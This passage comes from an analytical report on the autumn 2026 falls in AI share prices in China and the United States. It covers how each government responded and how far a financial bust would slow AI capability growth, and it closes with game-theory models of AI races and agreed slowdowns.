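Reuters found no obvious trigger. Traders blamed high prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from data centres.

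High prices are the best supported of these explanations. At its peak, the STAR50 traded at nearly 250 times its companies' earnings over the previous year. After the fall it still traded at about 100 times earnings, compared with 30 for the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the American Nasdaq exchange. A share price equals earnings multiplied by this ratio, so if the price and the ratio peaked together,

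change in earnings = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5

On that assumption, earnings rose by half while share prices fell by 40%, so investors had become less willing to pay for future growth.

Small investors had helped push prices up. They ordered 8,000 times as many shares in the robot maker Unitree as were on offer to them, and their price halved after trading began in August. Shares in the AI chipmakers MetaX and Moore Threads, which had risen 700% and 400% on their debuts in 2025, also lost half their value after July.

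The threat of foreign bans hurt some exporters. Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, which make optical parts that Washington may ban, fell roughly 60%, or 20 percentage points more than the index. But MetaX and Moore Threads sell mainly within China, where American export controls protect them from competition with Nvidia's best chips. Rivalry therefore probably deepened the exporters' fall but did not cause most of it.

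The fall could still reduce the money available for Chinese AI. Hong Hao of Lotus Asset Management told Reuters that it would stop many companies from listing their shares. But analysts quoted in CNA's *Has China's AI bubble burst* (2026) thought the fall need not harm the country's wider AI ambitions.

### The American fall

The Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, set a record on 6 October. Later that month Meta's shares plunged after its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, turned negative (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). On 26 October American technology shares were still only about 6% below their record.

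The sharpest one-day fall in months came on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4%. The Nasdaq-100 fell 6.4% and lost about $2.3 trillion in value. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the fall to voters' support for limits on data centres. *AI stock rout deepens but damage is limited by afternoon bounce* (Chauhan) says that Democratic gains were likely to bring more regulation and a slower, more expensive build-out.

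The pattern of losses fits that explanation, because suppliers would suffer most if local limits led companies to build fewer data centres. The chip designer AMD fell 17.3%, Nvidia 9.3% and GE Vernova, which supplies power equipment, 7.5%. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet, which buy such products, lost only 2–4%. However, any other reason to expect less construction would produce the same pattern. The timing also fits less well, because the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies had risen 3% the day after the vote.

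Anthropic listed its shares during the sell-off. It sold them to investors at $83, and they began trading at $112 on 19 November. By 25 November they had fallen as low as $73.85, which briefly valued the company at less than $1 trillion. That day the Nasdaq-100 was at one point 20% below its October record, but it recovered to close down only 0.6% for the day.

AI shares then recovered quickly. Anthropic closed at $110.76 on 1 December, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). The rally paused the next day, and the Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,689, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026). That was about 10.5% below its record.

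### The Nvidia affair

On 8 November, during these falls, Nvidia's board announced an independent inquiry into reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to TRT Haber's *ABD Hazine Bakanı*. Huang had reportedly had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, which American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American intelligence services reportedly concluded that she had passed information to Beijing, which denies it. Huang says he does not believe she was a spy or that he gave her confidential information.

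Huang resigned on 12 November and later offered to return. The board's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors the following week that the directors did not intend to reinstate Huang, according to Ajker Patrika's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. On 20 November Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was examining possible accounting problems at Nvidia. Nvidia's shares fell more than 12%, according to Common Dreams' *'Not One Dollar'*.

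President Trump, Vice President JD Vance and other officials spent that weekend lobbying for Huang's return. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate him, and Nvidia's shares rose 30%, according to *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO* (Ma, 2026). The board's own inquiry continues. On 2 December some members of Congress accused Huang of "wilful blindness" to national security after he acknowledged that Nvidia chips had reached China.

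In The Irish Times, Derek Halpenny of MUFG, who blames interest rates for the loss of confidence, dismissed Huang's return as a "sideshow". Index levels support him on that point. The Nasdaq Composite was already 11.9% below its record on 5 November, three days before Nvidia announced its inquiry, and it was slightly higher on 2 December. The affair may have made prices more volatile in between.

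Nvidia's shares did worse. On 1 December they were about 34% below their October record, though they had already been falling faster than the market before the affair.

### Rivalry, finance and domestic politics

Investors and analysts gave many reasons for the falls, which fit roughly into three groups:

| Cause | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | possible foreign bans on data-centre equipment | spying allegations, export controls, tariffs |
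| Finance | very high share prices | interest rates, debt, negative cash flow |
| Domestic politics | tax bills | limits on data centres, Democratic gains |

Finance appears to have mattered most in both countries. In the United States, companies that had borrowed heavily to build were under the most strain. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, has about $50 billion of debt. Chauhan reports that the yield on some of its bonds reached almost 18% in late November. The yield is the yearly return a buyer would earn if the company repaid in full, and it is a good guide to what the company would pay to borrow more.

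At that rate few data centres could cover their costs. The $10 billion data centre in the earlier example earns $2 billion a year at full use, after running costs. If its owner borrowed the whole $10 billion at 6%, interest would be $0.6 billion a year. At 18% it would be $1.8 billion, leaving only $0.2 billion a year to repay the loan.

The price of insurance against default tells a similar story. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, cites a Reuters figure of 13.14% a year for CoreWeave, so insuring $10 million of its debt would cost about $1.3 million a year. Roughly,

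yearly chance of default = price of insurance / share of the debt that lenders would lose

If lenders expected to lose 60% of their money in a default, the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt would imply a 22% chance of default each year. Insurers' own estimate is probably lower, because they charge extra for taking the risk. The price of insuring debt also reached record levels for Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX, but CoreWeave's bonds are a poor guide to the finances of a company like Alphabet.

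Investors also worried about circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys its products. Horowitz cites International Monetary Fund figures on 14 such deals since 2023, which involved roughly $300 billion of share purchases and $650 billion of debt. The customers also promised $1.4 trillion of payments. If one large customer failed, the supplier could lose both its investment and the expected sales. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, slightly more than its revenue in a single quarter.

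Interest rates do not explain the daily movements well. The yield on ten-year American government bonds fell on both 5 and 25 November, as investors moved from shares into safer assets. On 1 December the yield rose to 5.05%, its highest close since 18 November, according to Newsit's *Wall Street* (2026), yet AI shares also rose. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports that traders also saw a nearly 90% chance that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, would raise rates the following week. High rates more plausibly put slow pressure on companies that must keep borrowing.

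The rivalry explanation is weaker. The tariffs that Trump proposed on 25 November contributed to that morning's losses, but they would also apply to allies and would exempt chips from Taiwan and South Korea. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said on 1 December that the new export controls had not changed the company's growth plans.

Rivalry could still be the underlying cause of the financial problems, if fear of China led companies to borrow and build too much. But share prices would have fallen in much the same way if companies had overbuilt to win customers, so the falls don't show whether rivalry was responsible.

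### Results and spending plans

Companies' results were much better than their share prices suggested. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion, and the company raised its forecast for sales growth in 2028 to 75%, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*.

Good news often failed to lift share prices. The server maker HPE raised its annual revenue forecast, and its shares fell 16.3%. Dell raised its revenue and profit forecasts for the third time in 2026, and its shares fell 5.7% the next morning before recovering. Both companies' shares had risen a lot earlier in the year, so investors may already have expected strong results. By 1 December the S&P 500 traded at about 17 times its companies' expected earnings, the lowest ratio since 2023.

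By early December, the hyperscalers had shown no clear sign of changing their spending plans for 2027. Alphabet announced a $17 billion data-centre campus in Georgia on 2 December, and its shares fell 2.8% because investors worried about the cost. Amazon was seeking to raise $13 billion by selling notes convertible into shares. These are individual decisions rather than yearly totals, but they suggest that two of the largest spenders still wanted to build and could still expect to raise money.

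The United States had not had a bust by early December, since prices had partly recovered and money was still available. China was closer to one, because its fall was deeper and had lasted longer, and new share listings were likely to slow.

### How Beijing responded

The Chinese government bought shares, mostly through a loose group of state-backed investors known as the "national team". Its main member is Central Huijin, part of China's sovereign wealth fund. The group usually buys exchange-traded funds, which hold the shares in an index and trade like a single share. Analysts estimate the state's purchases from the money flowing into nine of these funds.

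| Time in 2026 | Estimated state buying (billion yuan) | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July | 60 | shares kept falling into the autumn |
| 19–23 October | 128.7 | the STAR50 was still down 40% on 26 October |
| 3 November | 76.7 | the STAR50 steadied the next day, while the CSI 300 slipped |
| 20 November | 90 | the CSI 300 fell again the next trading day |

*China's 'national team' injects 60 billion yuan to support A-shares* (Chi and Ma, 2026) reports the July figure, which covers two state companies that used cheap central bank loans to buy shares. The other figures are fund flows that Bloomberg compiled, reported in Geo News' *AI bubble bursts in China as STAR50 Index plunges 40%* (2026), Mint's *China Boosts Market Defense With National Team Buying, Buybacks* and The Business Times' *China's record state fund rescue masks deepening investor gloom*.

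The central bank also tried to attract other buyers. In early November it cut the rate on its loans for share buybacks from 1.25% to 1% and made the programme permanent. Regulators later let investors borrow more to buy shares by lowering the minimum deposit from 100% to 80%.

State purchases in the four episodes in the table add up to about 355 billion yuan ($53 billion), less than 0.4% of a stock market worth almost 95 trillion yuan. The state also bought at other times, so the true total is higher, but it was probably still too small to reverse the fall directly.

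Public promises may have worked better. On 27 November the State Council said it would strengthen the national team's role in steadying the market, but it did not say how much the state would spend. The CSI 300 rose 4.2% that day, its largest gain in two years, according to The Irish Times' *China mobilises 'national team' to boost its stock market* (2026). Small investors account for about 60% of daily trading in China, so official signals can move prices quickly.

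This is the clearest example so far of a government supporting share prices after investors lost confidence, but it is weak evidence that rivalry limits how far AI spending can fall. The national team also bought heavily in the crash of 2015 and after Trump's tariffs in 2025, so it might have done the same for any large sector. It sold shares in January and February 2026, when it apparently thought prices were rising too fast. On 20 November about half the money went into two funds that track large companies in many industries, although a STAR50 fund had received a record 13.8 billion yuan in July, as The Straits Times' *China's state support for tech stocks* (2026) reports.

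Buying existing shares also pays their sellers rather than the companies. Higher prices help a company only if it later issues new shares or borrows against its value. Winnie Wu of Bank of America says in The Standard's *What is China's 'national team'* that the buying has not solved China's shortage of compute or its limited capacity to make chips. The proposed state data-centre programme, at 400 billion yuan a year, would do more for AI than spending a similar sum on shares.

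### How Washington responded

The American government gave AI companies much less financial help. There is no sign that it bought their shares, lent them money or guaranteed their debts in response to the falls. On 21 October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed a "systemic" risk to the economy.

Trump's most direct intervention was the campaign to reinstate Huang. In *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports Trump's claim that he promised the board that if it took Huang back, his administration would not punish the company for possible breaches of export controls or securities laws. Pentagon officials also considered threatening Nvidia with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies' production, according to a Washington Post report retold in Attack of the Fanboy's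 *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. The Pentagon denies this.

Critics called the intervention a bailout. The former labour secretary Robert Reich said the government had deemed Nvidia and Huang "too big to fail" (Common Dreams, *'Too Big to Fail'*, 2026). The intervention raised Nvidia's market value by nearly $1 trillion in a day, but it cost the government no money and gave none to Nvidia. The shares then fell again, by as much as 8.5% on 25 November.

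Rivalry with China was one of Trump's reasons. He told CNBC that the United States needed Huang at Nvidia to keep its lead over China, according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'*. In another statement he stressed the American economy, and he said Nvidia's falling share price had helped him persuade the board. He also had a personal interest, since his investment accounts had bought at least $152,000 of Nvidia shares in September. If the promise not to punish Nvidia weakened export controls, the effort to protect one part of America's lead could undermine another part of it.

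The day after Huang's return, Trump said the government might take a stake in Nvidia, but he had not raised the idea with the company by 1 December. A stake would fit his record. His administration has announced 49 investments in companies since January 2025, worth $30.8 billion, according to Council on Foreign Relations figures that Osmonbekov cites. That total, spread across many industries and nearly two years, equals about 4% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026 alone.

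The Intel deal shows that a government stake is not always a rescue. The government converted $8.9 billion of funding it had awarded but not yet paid into a 9.9% stake, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says*, so Intel gave up shares for money it already expected. According to board papers from a shareholder lawsuit, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" (Primack, 2026, *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*). Nvidia has received no comparable grants to convert and does not need the government's money.

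Changes in rules may help AI companies more than a stake would. In an opinion article, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash or loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser regulation or tax relief. They count three recent measures as covert:

- In the summer the SEC signalled that it would exempt some data-centre debt from important rules, making that debt easier to sell to investors.
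- On 12 November the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents.
- In November the Senate passed a bill that would write many of the industry's preferred energy policies into law. The House of Representatives had not yet approved it when they wrote.

These measures could lower costs for AI companies, but they are poor evidence that the government was responding to the market. The SEC acted before American shares fell, and the administration had favoured lighter rules and faster permits since 2025. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists other help that was already in place, including a $1 billion loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres.

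The 2026 falls did not fully test the spending-floor argument, because the largest American companies kept spending and the government had no shortfall to cover. A sharp cut in their budgets would test it. Public money would then probably need support in Congress, where Democrats take control in January, and a bailout already has opponents on the left and the right. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog, wants lawmakers to promise "not one dollar more", while Horowitz warns fellow conservatives that national security must not become a "blank check" for companies that borrowed too much.

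## How far a financial bust would slow capability growth

The falls of autumn 2026 did not stop the largest companies from building, so the effect of a real bust on AI research can still only be estimated. A bust would affect research in stages, some of which take years. Finance would become more expensive, companies would order fewer data centres, less new compute would arrive, and researchers would run fewer experiments and train smaller models than planned.

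### From share prices to models

Share prices affect construction mainly through lenders. The European Central Bank warned in November that losses on AI shares could spread to bonds, because debt now pays for much of that construction, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil*.

This had already begun to happen. HeadTopics' *AI Debt Selloff Highlights Risks in Data Center Projects* describes a Reuters analysis of the gap between interest rates on AI bonds and safe ones. Over three months, the gap widened by a median of 1.18 percentage points for data-centre projects and 5.57 points for CoreWeave, but only 0.15 points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Weaker borrowers would therefore stop building first. But even CoreWeave has an alternative to paying almost 18%. It expects to borrow at 7–7.5% by offering Nvidia chips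 as security.

The later stages are slower:

| Activity | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Renting chips from a cloud company | almost none |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about 6 months |
| Building a large data centre | 1–2 years |
| Building a gigawatt data centre | about 2 years |
| Expanding a chip factory | about 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |
| Training a frontier model | up to about 9 months |

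Most of these times come from a 2025 essay by Epoch AI, and the gigawatt figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If these times are right, a loss of funding would start to reduce new compute after about six months, once companies had received the chips they had already ordered. The full effect on compute would take about two years, because builders would probably finish many of the data centres they had started. Training and testing models takes more time, so the best models might show little effect for a year and the full effect only after nearly three years.

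Existing contracts would also delay a fall in spending. The ECB estimates that the big technology companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at the end of June, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. Meta alone had committed to almost $700 billion of future spending by July, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*.

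Companies can renegotiate contracts when both sides would lose from a default. Freedom Bunker's *Musk Says “SoftBank Is Defaulting On Turbine Orders”* (2026) cites a November Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was discussing changes to its 2027 capacity plans. The article also says Microsoft was winding down an agreement to rent AI computing from Oracle.

Developers could limit the slowdown by moving chips from other work to training. In its 2025 essay, Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in developers' total compute slowed. Developers have less room to lengthen training runs. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach their most economical length, about nine months, by around 2027.

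### The growth arithmetic

Developers have increased the compute used to train frontier language models about fivefold a year since 2020. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year.

Flat spending would still add some compute, because chips keep getting cheaper for the work they do. Epoch AI finds that from 2023 to 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year, after inflation. Training compute would then grow 1.49-fold a year and effective compute 4.47-fold. Since this growth compounds, the right comparison uses logarithms:

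share of former pace = log(new yearly growth) / log(old yearly growth)

For flat spending, log(4.47) / log(15) is 0.55, so progress in effective compute would continue at 55% of its former pace.

| Case | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Share of former pace | Years to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 5× | 3× | 15× | 100% | 1.7 |
| Flat spending | 1.49× | 3× | 4.47× | 55% | 3.1 |
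| No new chips | 1× | 3× | 3× | 41% | 4.2 |
| Flat spending, slower algorithms | 1.49× | 1.73× | 2.58× | 35% | 4.9 |
| No new chips, slower algorithms | 1× | 1.73× | 1.73× | 20% | 8.4 |

In the last two rows, a shortage of compute also halves the pace of algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale, which lowers the growth factor from 3 to 1.73, the square root of 3.

The results depend on uncertain inputs. Epoch AI estimates the yearly gain from cheaper chips at 36–66%, so flat spending would leave 52–59% of the former pace. The gain could be larger in a bust, since Nvidia earns high margins and could cut its prices. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems grows only about 3.55-fold a year. With that starting rate, flat spending would leave 63% of the former pace.

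If the Epoch Capabilities Index followed effective compute exactly, its recent growth of 14 points a year would fall to about 8 with flat spending, and to about 5 if algorithmic progress slowed too. But the index follows effective compute only loosely, as shown by its faster growth after the first reasoning models.

Spending could flatten without a bust. In July 2026 the bank UBS expected growth in hyperscalers' capital expenditure to slow to 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028, according to Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. With 6% growth in spending, effective compute would grow at 57% of its former pace. But forecasters have repeatedly underestimated spending. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* reports that analysts had raised their forecasts for the five largest hyperscalers' 2027 spending by an average of 183%.

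A real bust would cut spending, though this might not be much worse than flat spending at first, because chips already in place keep working. With additions to the world's AI computing capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock is about 1.67 times the latest year's additions. If spending then halved, cheaper chips would still let buyers add 0.5 × 1.49, or 0.745, of the previous year's amount:

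growth in total compute = 0.745 / 1.67 = 45%

That is close to the 49% in the flat-spending case, assuming nobody retires old chips. The cases with no new chips fit a war over Taiwan better than a financial bust.

### Whether scarce compute would slow algorithms

Researchers disagree about how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. Those who see a strong link argue that new methods come from experiments, and a laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer experiments or only smaller ones.

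Small experiments may also miss the most valuable methods. An earlier study had found a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the gain for very small training runs might be only 20-fold over the same period, or 1.35-fold a year. Most of the gain at large scale came from replacing an older kind of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress may therefore come from having more compute, and it would shrink if compute stopped growing.

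Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), however, finds a good chance that limited compute would not prevent progress from speeding up if AI systems did AI research themselves, although it presents this as a rough research note. More efficient methods also reduce the compute that experiments need, so progress can partly offset a shortage. DeepSeek's work under export controls shows that a shortage can push developers to use compute more efficiently. An essay published by Epoch AI puts much more weight on bottlenecks in experimental compute and real-world data.

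In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expects limits on compute to slow progress somewhat and extra investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss. That investment might be hard to find in a bust, when laboratories would also have less money to hire researchers.

Current estimates of algorithmic progress vary too much to show how far a financial bust would slow capability growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites estimates of two- to sixfold a year. If algorithmic progress did not depend on compute at all, that range would put the flat-spending result between 47% and 64%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute, and found yearly savings from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. It calls this method quite unreliable because it found so few cases.

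Compute and algorithms have improved together for years, so it is hard to tell from the historical record how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing.

### A forecast for slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume a very strong link between compute and capability growth. They forecast METR's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

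In their model, the time horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. Since compute and time horizons had both grown at steady rates, Whitfill and his colleagues derive a simple rule:

growth in time horizon = constant × growth in compute

Both growth rates are measured in logarithms, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. If spending stayed flat, the time horizon would grow at only log(1.49) / log(5), or 25%, of its former pace. The researchers also tried a version in which people contribute to algorithms. If the number of people doing this work kept growing 1.6-fold a year, it would give about 34%, almost the same as the 35% in the table.

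They tested part of their forecasting model on two open-weight model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family were trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Time horizons rose with compute roughly as the forecasting model predicts, with some levelling off among the largest models. If that levelling off is real, a slowdown in compute would cause longer delays than their main forecast suggests.

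Whitfill and his colleagues then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. They found that AI would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than the old trend implied.

This forecast describes a planned slowdown, but a bust in 2027 would start the delay earlier. Both dates may be too late, because the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen at a pace that corresponds to time horizons doubling about every four months. The speed-up since 2024 is also evidence against strict proportionality to training compute, since it came from a new method while compute grew at its usual rate. The 25% result is best read as a pessimistic estimate, and the 55% as an optimistic one that assumes algorithmic progress would not slow at all.

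### What railways and telecoms left behind

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, compares the AI boom to earlier investment booms that ended in recession (Fortune, 2026). Those booms often hurt investors more than they hurt the technology. John Turner, a financial historian at Queen's University Belfast, calls this kind of boom a "useful bubble" because society keeps the infrastructure after investors lose their money.

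British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. The network still grew from under 2,000 miles to about 6,000 over the 1840s, and passengers and manufacturers used it for generations. Companies that owned about a quarter of US track went bankrupt after the panic of 1893, but trains kept running while bankers such as J. P. Morgan merged failed lines into larger companies.

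Telecoms companies made a similar mistake in the late 1990s, when they laid far more optical fibre than customers needed. Global Crossing, WorldCom and 360networks all went bankrupt, and their shareholders and lenders lost heavily. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond showing that demand eventually caught up. Internet companies then used the networks, though many of the companies that built them were gone.

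AI chips left unused after a bust would lose value faster than unused optical fibre. At the recent rate of improvement, a dollar buys about 7.3 times as much computing after five years, so new chips costing about $1.4 billion could then do the work of $10 billion of old ones. Old fibre can carry more data than when it was laid if better equipment is installed at each end.

Lenders also risk losing money if data centres lose their value quickly. Many AI companies rent their data centres. In Marketplace's *Tech stocks fall over concerns about data center debt* (2025), the finance professor Steven Kaplan asks whether the buildings and chips will still be worth anything when the leases end in, say, five years. The ECB warns that much of the debt will outlast the chips it paid for. Buildings, power lines and gas turbines last for decades, so a later wave of AI construction could reuse them.

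The chips would therefore be most useful if someone bought them quickly. That looks more likely than it was for fibre, since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes a May 2026 estimate that demand for running AI models was growing much faster than supply. Researchers might benefit from cheap computing for a year or two. But a fixed stock of cheap chips would not sustain the old pace of improvement, because AI has improved by using several times more compute each year. For this reason, a reader commenting on Benjamin Todd's newsletter argues that a bust would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet.

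### Who would buy the capacity

A bust would probably leave fewer, larger companies in control of AI computing. The consultancy Gartner expects 80% of neoclouds (smaller companies like CoreWeave that specialise in renting out AI chips) to stop operating independently by 2030, according to Mint's *AI spending vs returns*.

The most likely buyers are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reports that the rating agency Moody's considers their balance sheets very strong but rates Oracle only two notches above junk. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) notes that today's big technology companies produce far more cash than the fibre builders did.

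The four companies and Oracle could fund most of their current investment from the cash their businesses generate. In their latest quarter, they needed reserves or outside money for only about 14% of what they invested. Without either, they would have to cut spending by that much, but they would still be investing at a rate of almost $800 billion a year, nearly twice their 2025 total.

This calculation is optimistic because it leaves nothing for dividends or debt repayments, and because cloud income would fall if AI developers ran out of investors' money. The five companies are also becoming more dependent on outside finance. Analysts expect their yearly spending to rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, but their operating cash flow by only $340 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026).

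OpenAI and Anthropic would be more exposed to a bust than the hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If either company failed, Microsoft, Amazon or Google could hire its researchers and continue its work. Google and Meta already train their own models, so frontier research would not depend on any single rescue.

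Concentrating chips in fewer companies could also help training for a time. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their successors raised that share from 25% to 50%, they could double their compute without any new chips. At the old growth rate of fivefold a year, that would replace about five months of growth, and they could not easily repeat it. But fewer laboratories would mean less competition and fewer independent attempts to find better methods.

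Governments might also buy some of the capacity. Semafor's *AI stocks fall on valuation concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres, adding "if we get it wrong, that's on us". Even without guarantees, a state can buy cheaply after a bankruptcy. In 2003 ST Telemedia, owned by Singapore's government, paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, which had failed with debts of about $12 billion. A similar purchase could keep a bankrupt AI company's chips running at little cost, but the new owner would have to keep buying chips to restore the earlier pace of growth.

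## Whether rivalry rules out an agreed slowdown

Developers or governments could also choose to slow capability growth. By September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies publicly favoured a slowdown. Rivalry makes one harder, because a country that slows down alone could lose its lead, and a country that signs an agreement has to worry that the other will carry on in secret. The Soviet Union secretly continued its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no system of inspections.

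### When a promise is worth making

Suppose two countries would both rather slow down together than race, but each would do worst by slowing down alone. One of them might value the outcomes like this:

| Its own choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

Suppose two governments promise to slow AI development. For each government, slowing down is worth 10 if its rival keeps the promise and 0 if it doesn't, while racing is worth 8 if the rival keeps the promise and 4 if it doesn't. If p is the chance that the rival keeps its promise, slowing down is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), so slowing down is the better choice only if p is above two-thirds. Inspections could raise p that far even if the two governments dislike each other.

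Suppose that racing while the rival slows down is worth 12 instead of 8. The country would then do better by racing, whatever its rival did. An agreement could survive only if cheating brought a penalty, or if the rival would discover it and resume racing before the cheater gained much.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, describes a fuller model of this kind from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. In that model, no factor reduces the room for agreement more than a large advantage for the winner. Scott Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead assumes the largest possible advantage.

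### The race to the precipice

Rivals who fail to agree may also take more risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

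score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut its precautions enough to discourage the runner-up. A runner-up that trails by Δ can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so trying to win is worth at most s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up gives up if the second amount is at least as large as the first, which means that the leader can afford a safety level of

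s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.8 ahead runs a 20% risk of disaster, while a leader that is only 0.2 ahead runs an 80% risk. Halving the enmity would cut the second figure to 60%.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. Setting µ to 1 in the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
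|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team in that position has a 1/n chance of winning, so cutting its safety level s by a small amount ε lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The cut also raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The loss and the gain balance at s = µ/(en), a moderate level of caution. A team that learns it is weak has to cut safety further to have any chance of winning, as does a leader that learns a rival is close and wants to stay ahead.

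More competitors usually make a disaster more likely. The exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams then make it less likely that the winner is a weak team that took large risks.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues assumes that there is a single race whose winner takes everything, that precautions always slow a team down, and that all teams are equally hostile to each other. In practice, AI companies release new models every few months, and customers may pay more for a safer one. The teams in the model also have no way to make agreements, so it cannot show that agreements would fail. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by building trust, merging projects or agreeing to move away from the outcome the race would otherwise produce.

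In the model, information about a rival's capability does harm, so inspections might do harm by revealing how close a rival is. Inspectors would do less damage if they confirmed only that a rival was obeying a limit.

### The calls to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or temporarily pause frontier development together, Quartz reported. They wrote that this would need agreement from "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" (quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations). Some Chinese observers were suspicious. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its stock market listing only days earlier.

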